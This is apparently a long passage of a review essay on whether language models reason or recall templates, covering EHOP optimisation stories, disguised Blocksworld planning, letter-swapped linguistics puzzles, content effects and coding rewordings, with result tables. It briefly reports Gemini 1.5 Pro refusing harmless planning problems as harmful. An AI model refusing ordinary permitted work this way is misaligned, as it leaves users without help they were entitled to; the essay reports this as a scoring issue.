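Duchnowski and colleagues tested GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They tried several kinds of prompt. For the results below, the prompts for GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen included one worked example with a chain of thought, while R1's included no example. Qwen's optional thinking mode was off. The everyday figures are averages over three stories, and the inverted figures are for the textbook wording.

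| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring, textbook accuracy (%) | 60.0 | 52.0 | 54.7 | 100.0 |
| Change in everyday versions (points) | −4.7 | −19.6 | −1.4 | −2.9 |
| Change when inverted (points) | −59.3 | −52.0 | −44.0 | −62.0 |
| Knapsack, textbook accuracy (%) | 50.0 | 37.3 | 36.7 | 62.7 |
| Change in everyday versions (points) | −2.2 | −4.4 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
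| Change when inverted (points) | −4.7 | −26.0 | −23.4 | +4.6 |
| Travelling salesman, textbook accuracy (%) | 37.3 | 25.3 | 27.3 | 34.7 |
| Change in everyday versions (points) | −9.1 | −8.0 | −5.5 | −12.0 |
| Change when inverted (points) | −9.3 | −15.3 | −22.0 | −6.7 |

The stories lowered accuracy in all twelve comparisons, but usually not by much. With only 150 instances, GPT-4o's 2.2-point drop on knapsack could easily be due to chance. It would be surprising if all twelve drops were due to chance, although they aren't independent, since every model got the same instances.

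Results also vary with the story and the kind of prompt. GPT-4o solved 52.7% of the instances in one knapsack story, slightly more than in the textbook version, and 42.0% in another. When Qwen was prompted to think step by step without a worked example, it scored 16.4 points *higher* on the colouring stories than on the textbook version.

Duchnowski and colleagues ran a smaller test of OPRO, a method that repeatedly prompts a model to improve its earlier solutions, here up to 80 times per instance. With five cities, GPT-4o found the best trip every time in both wordings. With nine cities, it found the best trip 36% of the time in the textbook version and about 5% of the time in the stories. The five-city result doesn't show that wording is harmless in small problems, because five cities allow only twelve different trips, and a model with this many attempts will probably find the best one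 even if it understands the problem badly.

### Comparison with simple shortcuts

A greedy method takes whatever looks best at each step and never revises a choice. In the knapsack problem, it packs items in order of value per kilogram, highest first. In the example with three items, it starts with C, at €1.40 per kilogram, then has no room for A or B and ends up with €7 instead of €9.

Greedy methods solved 98.0% of EHOP's colouring instances and 75.3% of its knapsack instances, far more than GPT-4o did in the table above. On the travelling salesman problem, always going to the nearest unvisited city found the shortest route 30.7% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o did.

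Duchnowski and colleagues therefore made a hard subset from instances that these methods fail to solve. On the textbook versions of these instances, GPT-4o's accuracy was 25.0% for colouring, 14.7% for knapsack and 20.7% for the travelling salesman problem. They take this as evidence that models mostly follow a greedy strategy. The worked example in the prompt showed a greedy solution, which may have encouraged this, but even without an example, GPT-4o's knapsack accuracy fell from 48.0% to 18.0% on the hard subset. The hard subset also contains no graphs with four or five nodes, which explains part of the fall on colouring.

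On the hard knapsack instances, the stories raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 9.5 points and Qwen's by 8.3. Duchnowski and colleagues list several possible reasons for the odd knapsack results, such as how often knapsack problems appear in training data and how well the stories disguise them, but don't settle on one.

### The inverted versions test something else

The largest losses in the table come from inverted colouring. Inversion changes a rule, but the prompt is still written in terms of nodes and colours, so these losses are not evidence about realism.

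Inversion can also make a problem more work without changing the answer. In ordinary colouring, the prompt lists every pair of nodes that must differ. In the inverted version, it lists the pairs that *may* match, and the model has to work out which pairs must differ. A nine-node graph has 36 pairs to go through.

EHOP's inverted problems do allow a fair test of realism, because each story has an inverted version with the same rule as the inverted textbook prompt. On colouring, the inverted stories were much easier than the inverted textbook prompt. R1 solved 38.0% of the inverted instances in textbook wording and between 77.3% and 86.7% in the stories. GPT-4o solved 0.7% in textbook wording and an average of 29.3% in the stories. On the other two problems, GPT-4o did worse on the inverted stories than on the inverted textbook prompts, by 11.5 points on knapsack and 3.1 on the travelling salesman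 problem.

One plausible reason is that "color the nodes" strongly suggests the usual rule, while a teacher who wants only friends in a group is easy to understand. Duchnowski and colleagues checked whether models had solved the usual problem by mistake. Among GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted problems, only 10% on average would have been optimal under the usual rule, so they conclude that the difficulty involves more than misreading a word. But this average combines 28.6% on colouring with around 1% on each of the other two problems. It also leaves out answers that followed the usual rule but used one colour too many. Confusion with the familiar problem could therefore still explain a good part of the colouring result.

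### When the model writes a program for a solver

Another kind of prompt asks the model to translate the problem into an integer linear program, which is a set of equations and inequalities over whole numbers. For the three-item knapsack, let x<sub>A</sub> be 1 if A goes into the bag and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for B and C. The program is then

maximise 4x<sub>A</sub> + 5x<sub>B</sub> + 7x<sub>C</sub>, subject to 3x<sub>A</sub> + 4x<sub>B</sub> + 5x<sub>C</sub> ≤ 7.

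The model writes this in Python, and Gurobi, a commercial solver, finds the best values. Any difference in results between the two wordings must therefore come from the recovery step, from writing the code, or from translating the solver's output into an answer.

This method raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 89.3% on textbook knapsack problems and 86.0% on textbook travelling salesman problems. But the effect of the stories became inconsistent. On colouring problems, GPT-4o scored 43.8 points lower on the story versions than on the textbook versions, while Llama scored 20.7 points higher.

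Crashed programs account for much of these results. In one of the three colouring stories, 98.7% of GPT-4o's programs crashed. Without that story, its accuracy loss would still be large, at 38 points, and around half of its answers to the other two stories were legal but used too many groups. Llama's gain started from a textbook accuracy of only 14.0%, because 46.7% of its textbook programs crashed, and fewer crashed in the stories. Counting only programs that ran, Llama was right 26% of the time on the textbook version and between 29% and 59% on the stories.

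The clearest loss is GPT-4o's on the travelling salesman problem. Its accuracy fell from 86.0% to an average of 48.9%, though crashes were fairly rare in all three stories (11.3% at most). The problem is a standard exercise in solver tutorials, so GPT-4o may have reproduced a known program in response to the familiar wording. That would have been harder when the cities became tasks or delegates.

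The results for knapsack were different. When GPT-4o wrote Python, it lost 7.5 points if the problem was told as a story. When it wrote the same kind of program in a plainer file format, it solved 98.7% of the textbook instances and at least 99.3% in every story. Evidently it understood the stories well enough, and the gap in Python had another cause.

### Does it help to recognise the problem?

If models fail on stories because they don't identify the underlying textbook problem, naming it in the prompt should help. Duchnowski and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on one story per problem, adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the problem resembled graph colouring, knapsack or the travelling salesman problem.

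With a hint naming the problem, GPT-4o's solver programs got 62.7% of the student-group instances right, which removed the gap with the textbook version. Without the hint, accuracy had not exceeded 26.0% on any colouring story. The gap remained for the United Nations story, where accuracy with the hint was 46.7%, compared with 89.3% on the textbook version. When GPT-4o solved problems itself with the hint, its accuracy was 18 points higher on the lemonade story than on the textbook knapsack problem, mainly because the hint lowered textbook accuracy from 50% to 34%.

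R1 often recognised the problem without help. Duchnowski and colleagues searched its reasoning for the problem's name or a closely related term, and found one in 97% of the colouring stories, 79% of the knapsack stories and 46% of the travelling salesman stories, where R1 also lost the most accuracy. However, R1 recognised the base problem in every inverted colouring instance and still got most of them wrong, so recognising the problem is not enough when a rule has changed.

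Another explanation for many of R1's failures is that it ran out of tokens. It was limited to about 10,000 per answer, and it tends to try one candidate solution after another and check each several times. Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 of its unsuccessful attempts at solving problems directly. In 93 of them, R1 had reached the limit before settling on an answer.

R1's 12-point loss on the travelling salesman stories came entirely from responses that contained no usable answer. Every trip it gave was optimal, in the textbook version and in all three stories. The stories made R1 finish less often, perhaps because it took longer to identify the type of problem, and a higher limit might have narrowed or removed the gap. The loss on inverted colouring is different, because about half of R1's answers there broke the rules of the problem.

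Formatting also affected R1's solver programs. Duchnowski and colleagues reviewed 100 failures. In 41, R1 kept writing after its answer, although the prompt had told it to stop. Another 32 were Python errors, often an unclosed bracket. In 20, R1 copied the problem incorrectly, for example by omitting or inventing a link.

### Are the models reciting?

Duchnowski and colleagues conclude that standard models such as GPT-4o "seem to often recite when they appear to be reasoning", by which they mean that the models recall templates. They are more cautious about reasoning models, which sometimes did better on the stories, but regard the swings in accuracy as evidence that these models lack a robust method of reasoning.

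The evidence for recitation is weaker than this suggests. With a worked example and a chain of thought, GPT-4o kept more than 90% of its textbook accuracy on the colouring and knapsack stories and about three quarters of it on the travelling salesman stories. A model that could only repeat textbook solutions would presumably have lost much more. GPT-4o's textbook performance doesn't look like good recall either, because the greedy colouring method is standard textbook material and would have scored 98%. The strongest evidence for recitation is GPT-4o's solver code for the travelling salesman problem and the colouring programs that improved so much once the prompt named the problem.

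Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, treats EHOP as a test on unfamiliar types of problem and takes its results as evidence that models rely more on pattern recognition than on general reasoning. But the graphs Lappin reproduces from EHOP show accuracy falling as textbook instances get larger, which is evidence about the effect of size rather than everyday wording. Settling the wider dispute over recall and reasoning also requires other kinds of experiment.

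EHOP also has limited relevance to real use. Duchnowski and colleagues write that they didn't build it to predict accuracy on real-world problems. Tourists rarely give every museum in Paris a numerical score, and scheduling an airline's crews involves more than a single textbook problem. R1 finds the underlying problem and then uses a known method, which is sensible for EHOP but could fail on a task that has no single textbook equivalent.

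### Other tests of the same idea

Similar experiments on graph colouring give mixed results. *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) asked models whether graphs of up to eight nodes could be coloured with a given number of colours. It described the same graphs mathematically, as cities joined by highways, and as friends who refuse to wear the same colour of shirt. Gemini 1.5 Pro generally did better than average on the friends version. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on it when a colouring existed, but better when none did. This pattern would appear if the friends version made these two models more likely to answer "impossible" without changing their skill. The size of the gap would then depend on how many impossible graphs the test contains.

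Heyman and Zylberberg's follow-up, *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025), gave reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 2,500 trials each per wording, on eight-node graphs with four colours. On graphs that could be coloured, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate was above 10% in the mathematical wording and above 20% in the friends version. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, made no errors in the mathematical wording and two in the friends version. Grok 3 Mini, at its low setting, did better in the friends version than in the mathematical wording.

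Many of the errors came from the models inventing links that weren't in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly called a graph impossible 39 times in the mathematical wording, and in 33 of these cases its answer would have been right if the invented links were real. The models most often invented a link between the last two nodes, which were 6 and 7 in the mathematical version and George and Heather in the story. Heyman and Zylberberg found this mistake with both wordings, though sometimes more often with one than the other.

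Results also vary in studies of solver programs. In *When Words Change the Model* (2025), replacing printed boxes with advertisement panels in a design problem made almost no difference to three models. In a scheduling problem from the same study, none of them produced a valid schedule for either modified version. *OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on ten kinds of optimisation problem, among them knapsack and travelling salesman. It concludes that models using a solver struggle mainly with formulating constraints correctly, not with understanding the description. If so, presenting a problem as a story without changing its constraints should do little harm to performance.

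The closest study to a repeat of EHOP on 2026 models found much larger losses. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write Python programs for twelve families of problems. Each family has an NP-complete version, which no known algorithm can solve quickly in every case, and a closely related version that a computer can solve quickly. For example, colouring a graph with three colours is NP-complete, but colouring it with two is easy. When the textbook wording was disguised, average accuracy fell from 61.4% to 41.9% on the NP-complete problems and from 86.0% to 56.4% on the easy ones.

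These figures overstate the effect of ordinary rewording, because the rewrites were designed to make models fail. One model rewrote each problem and a panel of four others tried to solve it, repeating for up to ten rounds or until all four failed. Some rewrites also create extra work by stating limits indirectly or adding constraints that don't affect the answer.

The averages also combine very different models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of the disguised easy problems, counting both mild and severe disguises, so the disguises lowered its accuracy by less than six points on average even if it solved every original. It solved 68.4% of the disguised NP-complete problems, but Sayeedi and colleagues report accuracy on the originals only as an average over all twelve models, so the disguises could have lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by anywhere from zero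 to about 32 points.

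## What happens when familiar words are replaced by meaningless ones?

EHOP's stories express formal problems in everyday words. Researchers can also do the opposite by replacing the familiar words in a problem with meaningless ones while keeping every rule the same. If a model then does worse, the familiar words were helping it, and an abstract test of the same skill would understate how well the model works with ordinary language.

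### Blocksworld in three vocabularies

These experiments usually use Blocksworld, a problem in which a single hand stacks blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can't lift, or place a block on, any block that has another on top of it. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, stack one on another, or unstack one from another. Suppose block C is on block A, B is next to them on the table, and the goal is a tower with C at the bottom, A in the middle and B on top. A valid plan is to unstack C from A, put C down, pick up A, stack A on C, pick up B and stack B on A.

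*PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, also contains disguised versions of Blocksworld, with misleading words or random strings as names. In Mystery Blocksworld, the best-known version, the words are misleading. "Pick up" becomes "attack", and "C is on A" becomes "C craves A". Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, use uninformative names instead, such as pred7 for "on". The action of picking up a block looks like this in each vocabulary:

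| | Ordinary words | Misleading words | Uninformative names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up | attack | act1 |
| Must be true beforehand | block is clear, block is on the table, hand is empty | province, planet, harmony | pred3, pred1, pred5 |
| Becomes true | hand is holding the block | pain | pred2 |

In all three vocabularies, the action also makes the three facts in the middle row false. An ordinary planning program only applies the rules, so it does equally well whichever vocabulary is used.

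A name like pred3 gives a model no help, but a name like "attack" in Mystery Blocksworld can mislead it, since real attacks don't require harmony. A low score on Mystery Blocksworld can therefore mean either that a model needs helpful words or that it can't ignore misleading ones.

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, compared several ways of renaming the words in 35 games written in a formal rule language. The models had to work out the state of a game after five moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) got the whole state right 73.4% of the time with the original names, 64.3% with random strings, 58.3% with numbered placeholders (term1, term2) and 52.3% with unrelated everyday nouns such as "chair". The other three models also did worst with the everyday nouns. The researchers suggest that the nouns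 bring in meanings that conflict with the rules, and that placeholders are easy to mix up because they look alike.

Random strings can be hard for models to process because models split them into odd fragments. In *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023), ChatGPT reasoned better with short labels such as r1 than with garbled letters. No replacement vocabulary is completely neutral, so a drop in performance after renaming may be partly due to the new names themselves.

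### From near zero to a small loss

Early models almost completely failed at Mystery Blocksworld. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, gave ten models 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and the same problems disguised by replacing the familiar words. Llama 3.1 405B did best on the ordinary version, at 62.6%, but solved only 0.8% of the disguised problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 54.8% to zero. Even with a worked example in the prompt, no model reached 5% on the disguised problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score on them because it refused to answer, on the grounds that a response would be harmful. This refusal had nothing to do with planning, which is a good reason to count refusals separately.

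OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, solved 97.8% of problems in ordinary words, 52.8% with the misleading words and 37.3% with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues also changed the format of the random-string prompts to PDDL, a standard formal language for planning problems, so these results don't show that random strings are harder than misleading words.

The most recent scores come from a harder set of tasks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which now includes a model from 2026, uses 45 newly generated tasks for each of eight planning problems. Its Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks. Each task has two versions, both in PDDL, and the disguised version replaces all names with random strings.

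| | All tasks solved (of 360), ordinary names | All tasks, random strings | Blocksworld solved (of 45), ordinary names | Blocksworld, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |

When random strings replaced the familiar words, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro still nearly matched the best of three conventional planning programs, which solved 234 tasks. The Blocksworld results are noisier, and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more of those tasks with random strings than with the original words.

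Recognising the disguised problems doesn't seem to explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro lost so little. In its reasoning, it consistently identified Blocksworld and three of the other problems from their structure, but never the remaining four. If it depended on recognition, it should have lost much more on those four, but its total fell by seven tasks in each group (from 104 to 97 and from 141 to 134). Random strings also made its reasoning much longer, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536 tokens, so part of the loss may come from running out of tokens.

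### Renaming the same 40 problems in steps

Debnath and colleagues replaced the names gradually. They took 40 Blocksworld problems that a simple search program can solve, and gave meaningless names to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the actions and facts. All the prompts were in PDDL, so the starting position, the goal, the rules and the length of the shortest plan were the same at every level. Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model without reasoning training, wrote a plan for each version. A program then carried out each plan and checked whether every action was allowed and the last one reached the goal.

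| Names replaced | Valid plans (of 40) | Success rate | 95% confidence interval | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% | 0% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% | 0% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% | 0% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% | 0% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% | 0% |

The model always attempted a plan, but it lost accuracy by writing malformed actions and actions that the rules didn't allow at that point. On an abstract test using only the fully renamed problems, it would have scored 40%, well below what it achieves with words like "stack" and "clear".

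With 40 problems, the differences between neighbouring levels mean little. The small rise at the end is a single problem, and Debnath and colleagues rely only on the overall fall. The first and last confidence intervals overlap slightly, but they don't account for both results coming from the same problems. McNemar's test would, but it needs the paired results, which the paper doesn't report. The fall from 27 to 16 would be significant at the 0.05 level in an exact McNemar's test as long as the model, after full renaming, solved no more than seven of the 13 problems it had failed in ordinary words. That seems likely, since there is no obvious reason why meaningless names would help it solve more.

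Another result in the same paper shows how much the pairing matters. On two separately generated sets of 40 problems, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% in ordinary words and 35% with meaningless names, which Debnath and colleagues cannot explain. From these two scores alone, a reader would conclude that renaming does no harm. However, the two smaller models that could solve any of the ordinary problems lost accuracy: Gemma 2 9B fell from 40% to 27.5%, and Qwen 2.5-14B from 40% to zero.

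The study is good evidence that one older model depended on familiar vocabulary. Debnath and colleagues lacked the resources to test leading models and make no claim about them. The results from Corrêa and colleagues suggest that a strong 2026 model would show a much smaller fall in performance in the same experiment.

### Do models form a shared idea of each action?

If a model can solve Blocksworld in many different vocabularies, it may have a general idea of what each action does. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) looked for such an idea inside QwQ-32B, a reasoning model released in March 2025 that anyone can download. The researchers gave it 300 four-block puzzles in ordinary words and in 15 disguised vocabularies, and tried five more vocabularies in a side test.

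QwQ solved 96% of the puzzles in ordinary words. In disguise, its accuracy depended heavily on which words replaced the originals:

| Names for pick up, put down, stack and unstack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
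| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |

Kharlapenko and colleagues infer that words are hardest to reinterpret when they already form a coherent picture, such as gardening. The cooking verbs don't fit this very well, because performance with them was about the same as with nonsense words. QwQ recognised Blocksworld more easily when the words were replaced by random strings, which have no meaning at all. It translated the strings back, which took about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000.

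The change in names doesn't explain the whole fall from 96%, because the prompts also differ in format. The ordinary prompt explains the rules in everyday sentences, while the disguised prompts list the facts that each action requires and changes. Kharlapenko and colleagues also cut off answers at 24,576 tokens, which may have ended some long attempts early. Comparing the disguised vocabularies with each other gives better evidence about the effect of names, since those prompts share a format.

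Kharlapenko and colleagues examined the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a network produces for each token. At successive points in the reasoning, they averaged these lists over the mentions of each action, then subtracted the average for all four actions to isolate what was particular to that one. The similarity between the representations of "attack" and "plant", which both stand for "pick up", rose during the reasoning and levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, while representations of different actions moved apart. The same shift occurred in ordinary Blocksworld, so it isn't just a response to strange names.

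QwQ's base model, which had no reasoning training, showed a similar shift when it processed QwQ's reasoning. The ability to adapt a word's representation to its context therefore seems to come from ordinary language training. Reasoning training may help mainly by making the model write enough text to use that ability.

These changes could still be a by-product with no effect on the answers. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested this by taking representations from late in successful attempts and mixing them into the early reasoning on other puzzles. Representations averaged over all the vocabularies raised accuracy by 1.8 points at the best layer, while mixing in random numbers at that layer lowered it by 0.4 points. In Mystery Blocksworld, the gain reached 11 points at the best of four layers. Subtracting the adapted representations instead left accuracy 2.9 points lower than subtracting mismatched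 ones.

They also replaced the model's representations of the disguised names with the shared averages. This worked better than giving each action the average for a different action. But QwQ kept reasonable accuracy even when they used the same list of numbers for every action, so solving the puzzles evidently doesn't depend much on these representations alone.

The statistical support for the gains is weak. Three of the eight steering conditions passed a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, and none would pass after a correction for running eight tests. The convergence is much clearer, and Kharlapenko and colleagues also found it in several other models. QwQ seems to form a partly abstract representation of "pick up" that carries over from one vocabulary to another. But its performance still depends on the wording, because accuracy ranged from 5% to 48% even when the random strings are excluded.

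### When knowledge replaces the reasoning

In Blocksworld, familiar words make the rules easier to follow, but the model still has to find a plan. In other tests, a model can use prior knowledge instead of reasoning. Problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition, give students phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and students have to work out the grammar. A model that can already translate Welsh can solve a Welsh problem without working out the grammar from the examples.

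*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prevented this by swapping letters in 82 of these problems. Experts wrote separate rules for each problem to keep it solvable. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is -siz after e or i and -suz after o or u. If a swap separated these pairs of vowels, the pattern students are supposed to find would disappear.

Swapping letters lowered the best score from about 0.59 on the original spelling to 0.48, which GPT-5 achieved. The drop was largest for widely spoken languages and reached about 0.59 on one Japanese and one Finnish problem. Khouja and colleagues also removed the information needed to solve the problems. GPT-4o still answered 8% correctly in the original spelling, some of them by direct translation, but only 2% after the letter swaps.

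The models' knowledge of the languages probably explains more of the drop than memorised solutions do. Khouja and colleagues found a similar drop when they tested some of the models on five problems from 2025 before the problems were online.

Unfamiliar spelling may also be harder for anyone to work with. In a trial with 172 people on six fairly easy problems, those who got the altered spelling scored 5.7 points lower. On the same problems, the models lost 8.6 points on average, but the reasoning models lost 5.8, about the same as people. Some of the drop from 0.59 to 0.48 may therefore come from the difficulty of reading strange text rather than from lost shortcuts.

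### Believable content helps people and models

Suppose all students read, and some people who read write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the people who write essays might all be non-students. Many people accept the argument anyway. They are much less likely to accept it when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", so that the conclusion becomes "some students are professors". People reason more accurately when what they already believe agrees with the logic, which psychologists call a content effect.

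Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, compared people with models of the PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 generation on new problems of this kind. People and models were both more accurate when a valid argument had a believable conclusion or an invalid argument had an unbelievable one. The most common mistake was to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion sounded true.

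A similar effect appeared in the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over D and 7, but people tend to choose D and 3. The task becomes easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Models also did better with realistic rules, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five models. In simple comparisons, such as whether seas are smaller than puddles if puddles are bigger than seas, content had no detectable effect on accuracy for people or models.

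The size of the effect varies widely among newer models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared arguments whose logic agrees with intuition with those whose logic conflicts with it. Llama 3.3 70B scored 85.3% on the first group and 53.6% on the second, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100.0% and 98.6%. The arguments may have been too easy to reveal a bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro, since its planning scores still fell when meaningless names replaced familiar ones.

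### When is content an aid, and when is it a shortcut?

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that relying on content may be sensible, because most situations people meet are familiar and believable, so prior knowledge usually leads to the right inference. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that penalises this reliance by dividing each system's accuracy by a number that grows with the content effect. The penalty is reasonable for a test of logical validity, because validity doesn't depend on whether a conclusion is believable. There is no such reason to penalise a model that updates a hospital's patient list for using the meaning of "discharged" to remove a patient.

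Content is a legitimate aid when it agrees with the rules and real descriptions of the task will contain it. It becomes a shortcut when it lets a model answer without the ability the test is supposed to measure, or when the model follows it even though it contradicts the stated rules. For example, a translator needs to know Welsh, but that knowledge is a shortcut in a test of working out the language's grammar.

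In one game studied by Świechowski and colleagues, common sense suggests that players lose the goods they hold when they buy or grow a different kind, but the written rules accidentally left out this detail. The Gemini models simulated the game as if it were included, so their answers were formally wrong. When asked directly whether the rules contained mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission. Someone who had forgotten to include the detail might welcome the correction, but someone who had left it out on purpose would get the wrong result without warning.

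A fair test of procedure-following should therefore include problems in which the usual meanings of the words conflict with the stated rules. To predict performance in use, it is better to test models with the vocabulary that users will write in. Qwen 2.5-72B's score of 67.5% is more relevant for people who say "stack" and "clear", while its score of 40% is more relevant for a company whose records consist of internal codes.

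## What explains a difference in accuracy between two wordings?

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 formal queue problems, but only 70 of the same 100 when a receptionist's notes describe them. The model may have solved the formal versions by recalling textbook solutions, and the notes may not resemble the textbook problems closely enough for it to do the same. It may have misread who arrived and who left. It may have read the notes correctly but lost track of the queue because they are long and full of unrelated details. The test may be flawed, for example because a note is ambiguous or the model ran out of tokens. Or the model may have no general skill with queues, only a collection of tricks that each work for some prompts.

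Template recall and a lack of general skill are easy to confuse. A model that recalls some answers may still be able to work out others, just as a person who remembers that 12 × 12 is 144 may still be able to multiply 17 by 23.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A control that helps to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Template recall | The model gives the familiar answer even when a rule is different | Keep the familiar wording but change a rule |
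| Failed recovery | The model lists the wrong objects or operations, but succeeds when it receives the right list | Add the correct structure to the story |
| Weaker execution in long or noisy text | The model lists the structure correctly and then makes mistakes | Pad the formal prompt to the length of the story |
| Fault in the test | The gap shrinks when researchers repair the test | Remove ambiguous items, raise the token limit, rerun the original prompts |
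| No general skill | Accuracy is low on unfamiliar kinds of instance in every wording | Vary the size and structure of formal problems |

Several of these explanations can apply to one model. DeepSeek-R1 failed on EHOP mostly because it reached its token limit, while GPT-4.1 failed on the stories about planets and tunnels mainly at the execution step.

### Does an algorithm's name trigger recall?

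A prompt that names a famous algorithm might lead a model to reproduce a stored solution without using the rest of the prompt. In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) tested this by varying the name and the description separately. They asked two models to write programs for six algorithms, such as one that finds the centre of a tree (a connected graph without loops). Some prompts gave a correct description with the right name, a different algorithm's name, an invented name or no name. Others gave a corrupted description, for example with one decision rule swapped. The researchers then ran each program and compared its output with the true algorithm's.

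Corrupting the description lowered scores more than giving a wrong name did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the name triggered recall. With a correct description, gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scored between 85% and 92% whatever name came with it. Its score fell to 13% with a moderately corrupted description and to zero with a severely corrupted one. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern with much lower scores, 12% to 22% on correct descriptions and 4% on corrupted ones.

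Nearly all of the 13% comes from one algorithm, transitive reduction, which removes every link in a graph that a longer route makes redundant. On this algorithm, gpt-oss-20B still produced the standard output 75% of the time after the swap. The model may not have applied the new rule, or the new rule may rarely have changed the output.

The experiment rules out that gpt-oss-20B simply looked up these algorithms by name, but not that the descriptions prompted recall. All six algorithms are standard, although Maveli and colleagues call them novel, and a model could recognise them without their names. The low scores on corrupted descriptions show only that the model didn't produce the standard output. To find out whether it followed the altered rule correctly, the researchers would have to compare its output with what that rule gives. They acknowledge that outputs alone can't fully distinguish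 recall from working out a solution.

*ALIAS* (2026) provides similar evidence about a stronger model. It tests whether models can write specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how a computer system may behave, and whether they do worse after renaming. Some renamed descriptions still contained famous names, such as the dining philosophers, a classic problem about sharing resources. Claude Opus 4.8 was correct on 13.8% of attempts at 32 tasks with such a name and 52.1% at 58 tasks without one. The famous problems may be harder, so these figures show little by themselves. More usefully, *ALIAS* found that a known name didn't prevent the drop in accuracy after renaming, though it should have if the model was using the name to recall a solution.

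### Do synonyms make coding questions harder?

Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, argue that models solve coding questions from memory. They gave GPT-4o 1,191 questions from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, and it solved 63%. They then had GPT-4o replace one important word with a synonym in each of 750 questions it had solved. It solved 694 (93%) of the reworded questions, and about 91% with two or three synonyms.

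The selection of questions, rather than their wording, could have produced the drop from 100% to 93%. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 100 questions, however they are worded. It will solve about 90 of them at first. If we keep only those 90 and ask them again in the same words, it will solve about 81, so its score on them will fall from 100% to about 90%. Jo and colleagues don't report a second run of the original questions, so we can't tell how much of the seven-point drop comes from chance.

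They also counted changes in only one direction, and McNemar's test needs the counts in both. GPT-4o failed on 56 questions after a one-word change, but they didn't check how many of the 441 questions outside the set it would have solved with a synonym. If it had solved 56 of these, about one in eight, rewording would have had no net effect.

The results rule out recall that depends on the exact text of a stored question, because most of the solved problems were still solved after three words were replaced with synonyms. A model could still retrieve a stored solution by matching the question approximately.

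Another part of Jo and colleagues' study has better evidence of contamination. GPT-4o did worse on more recent medium and hard questions, which its training data was less likely to contain. But the newer questions might also be harder than older ones with the same difficulty label. The study included no reasoning models.

### The same question with new names and numbers

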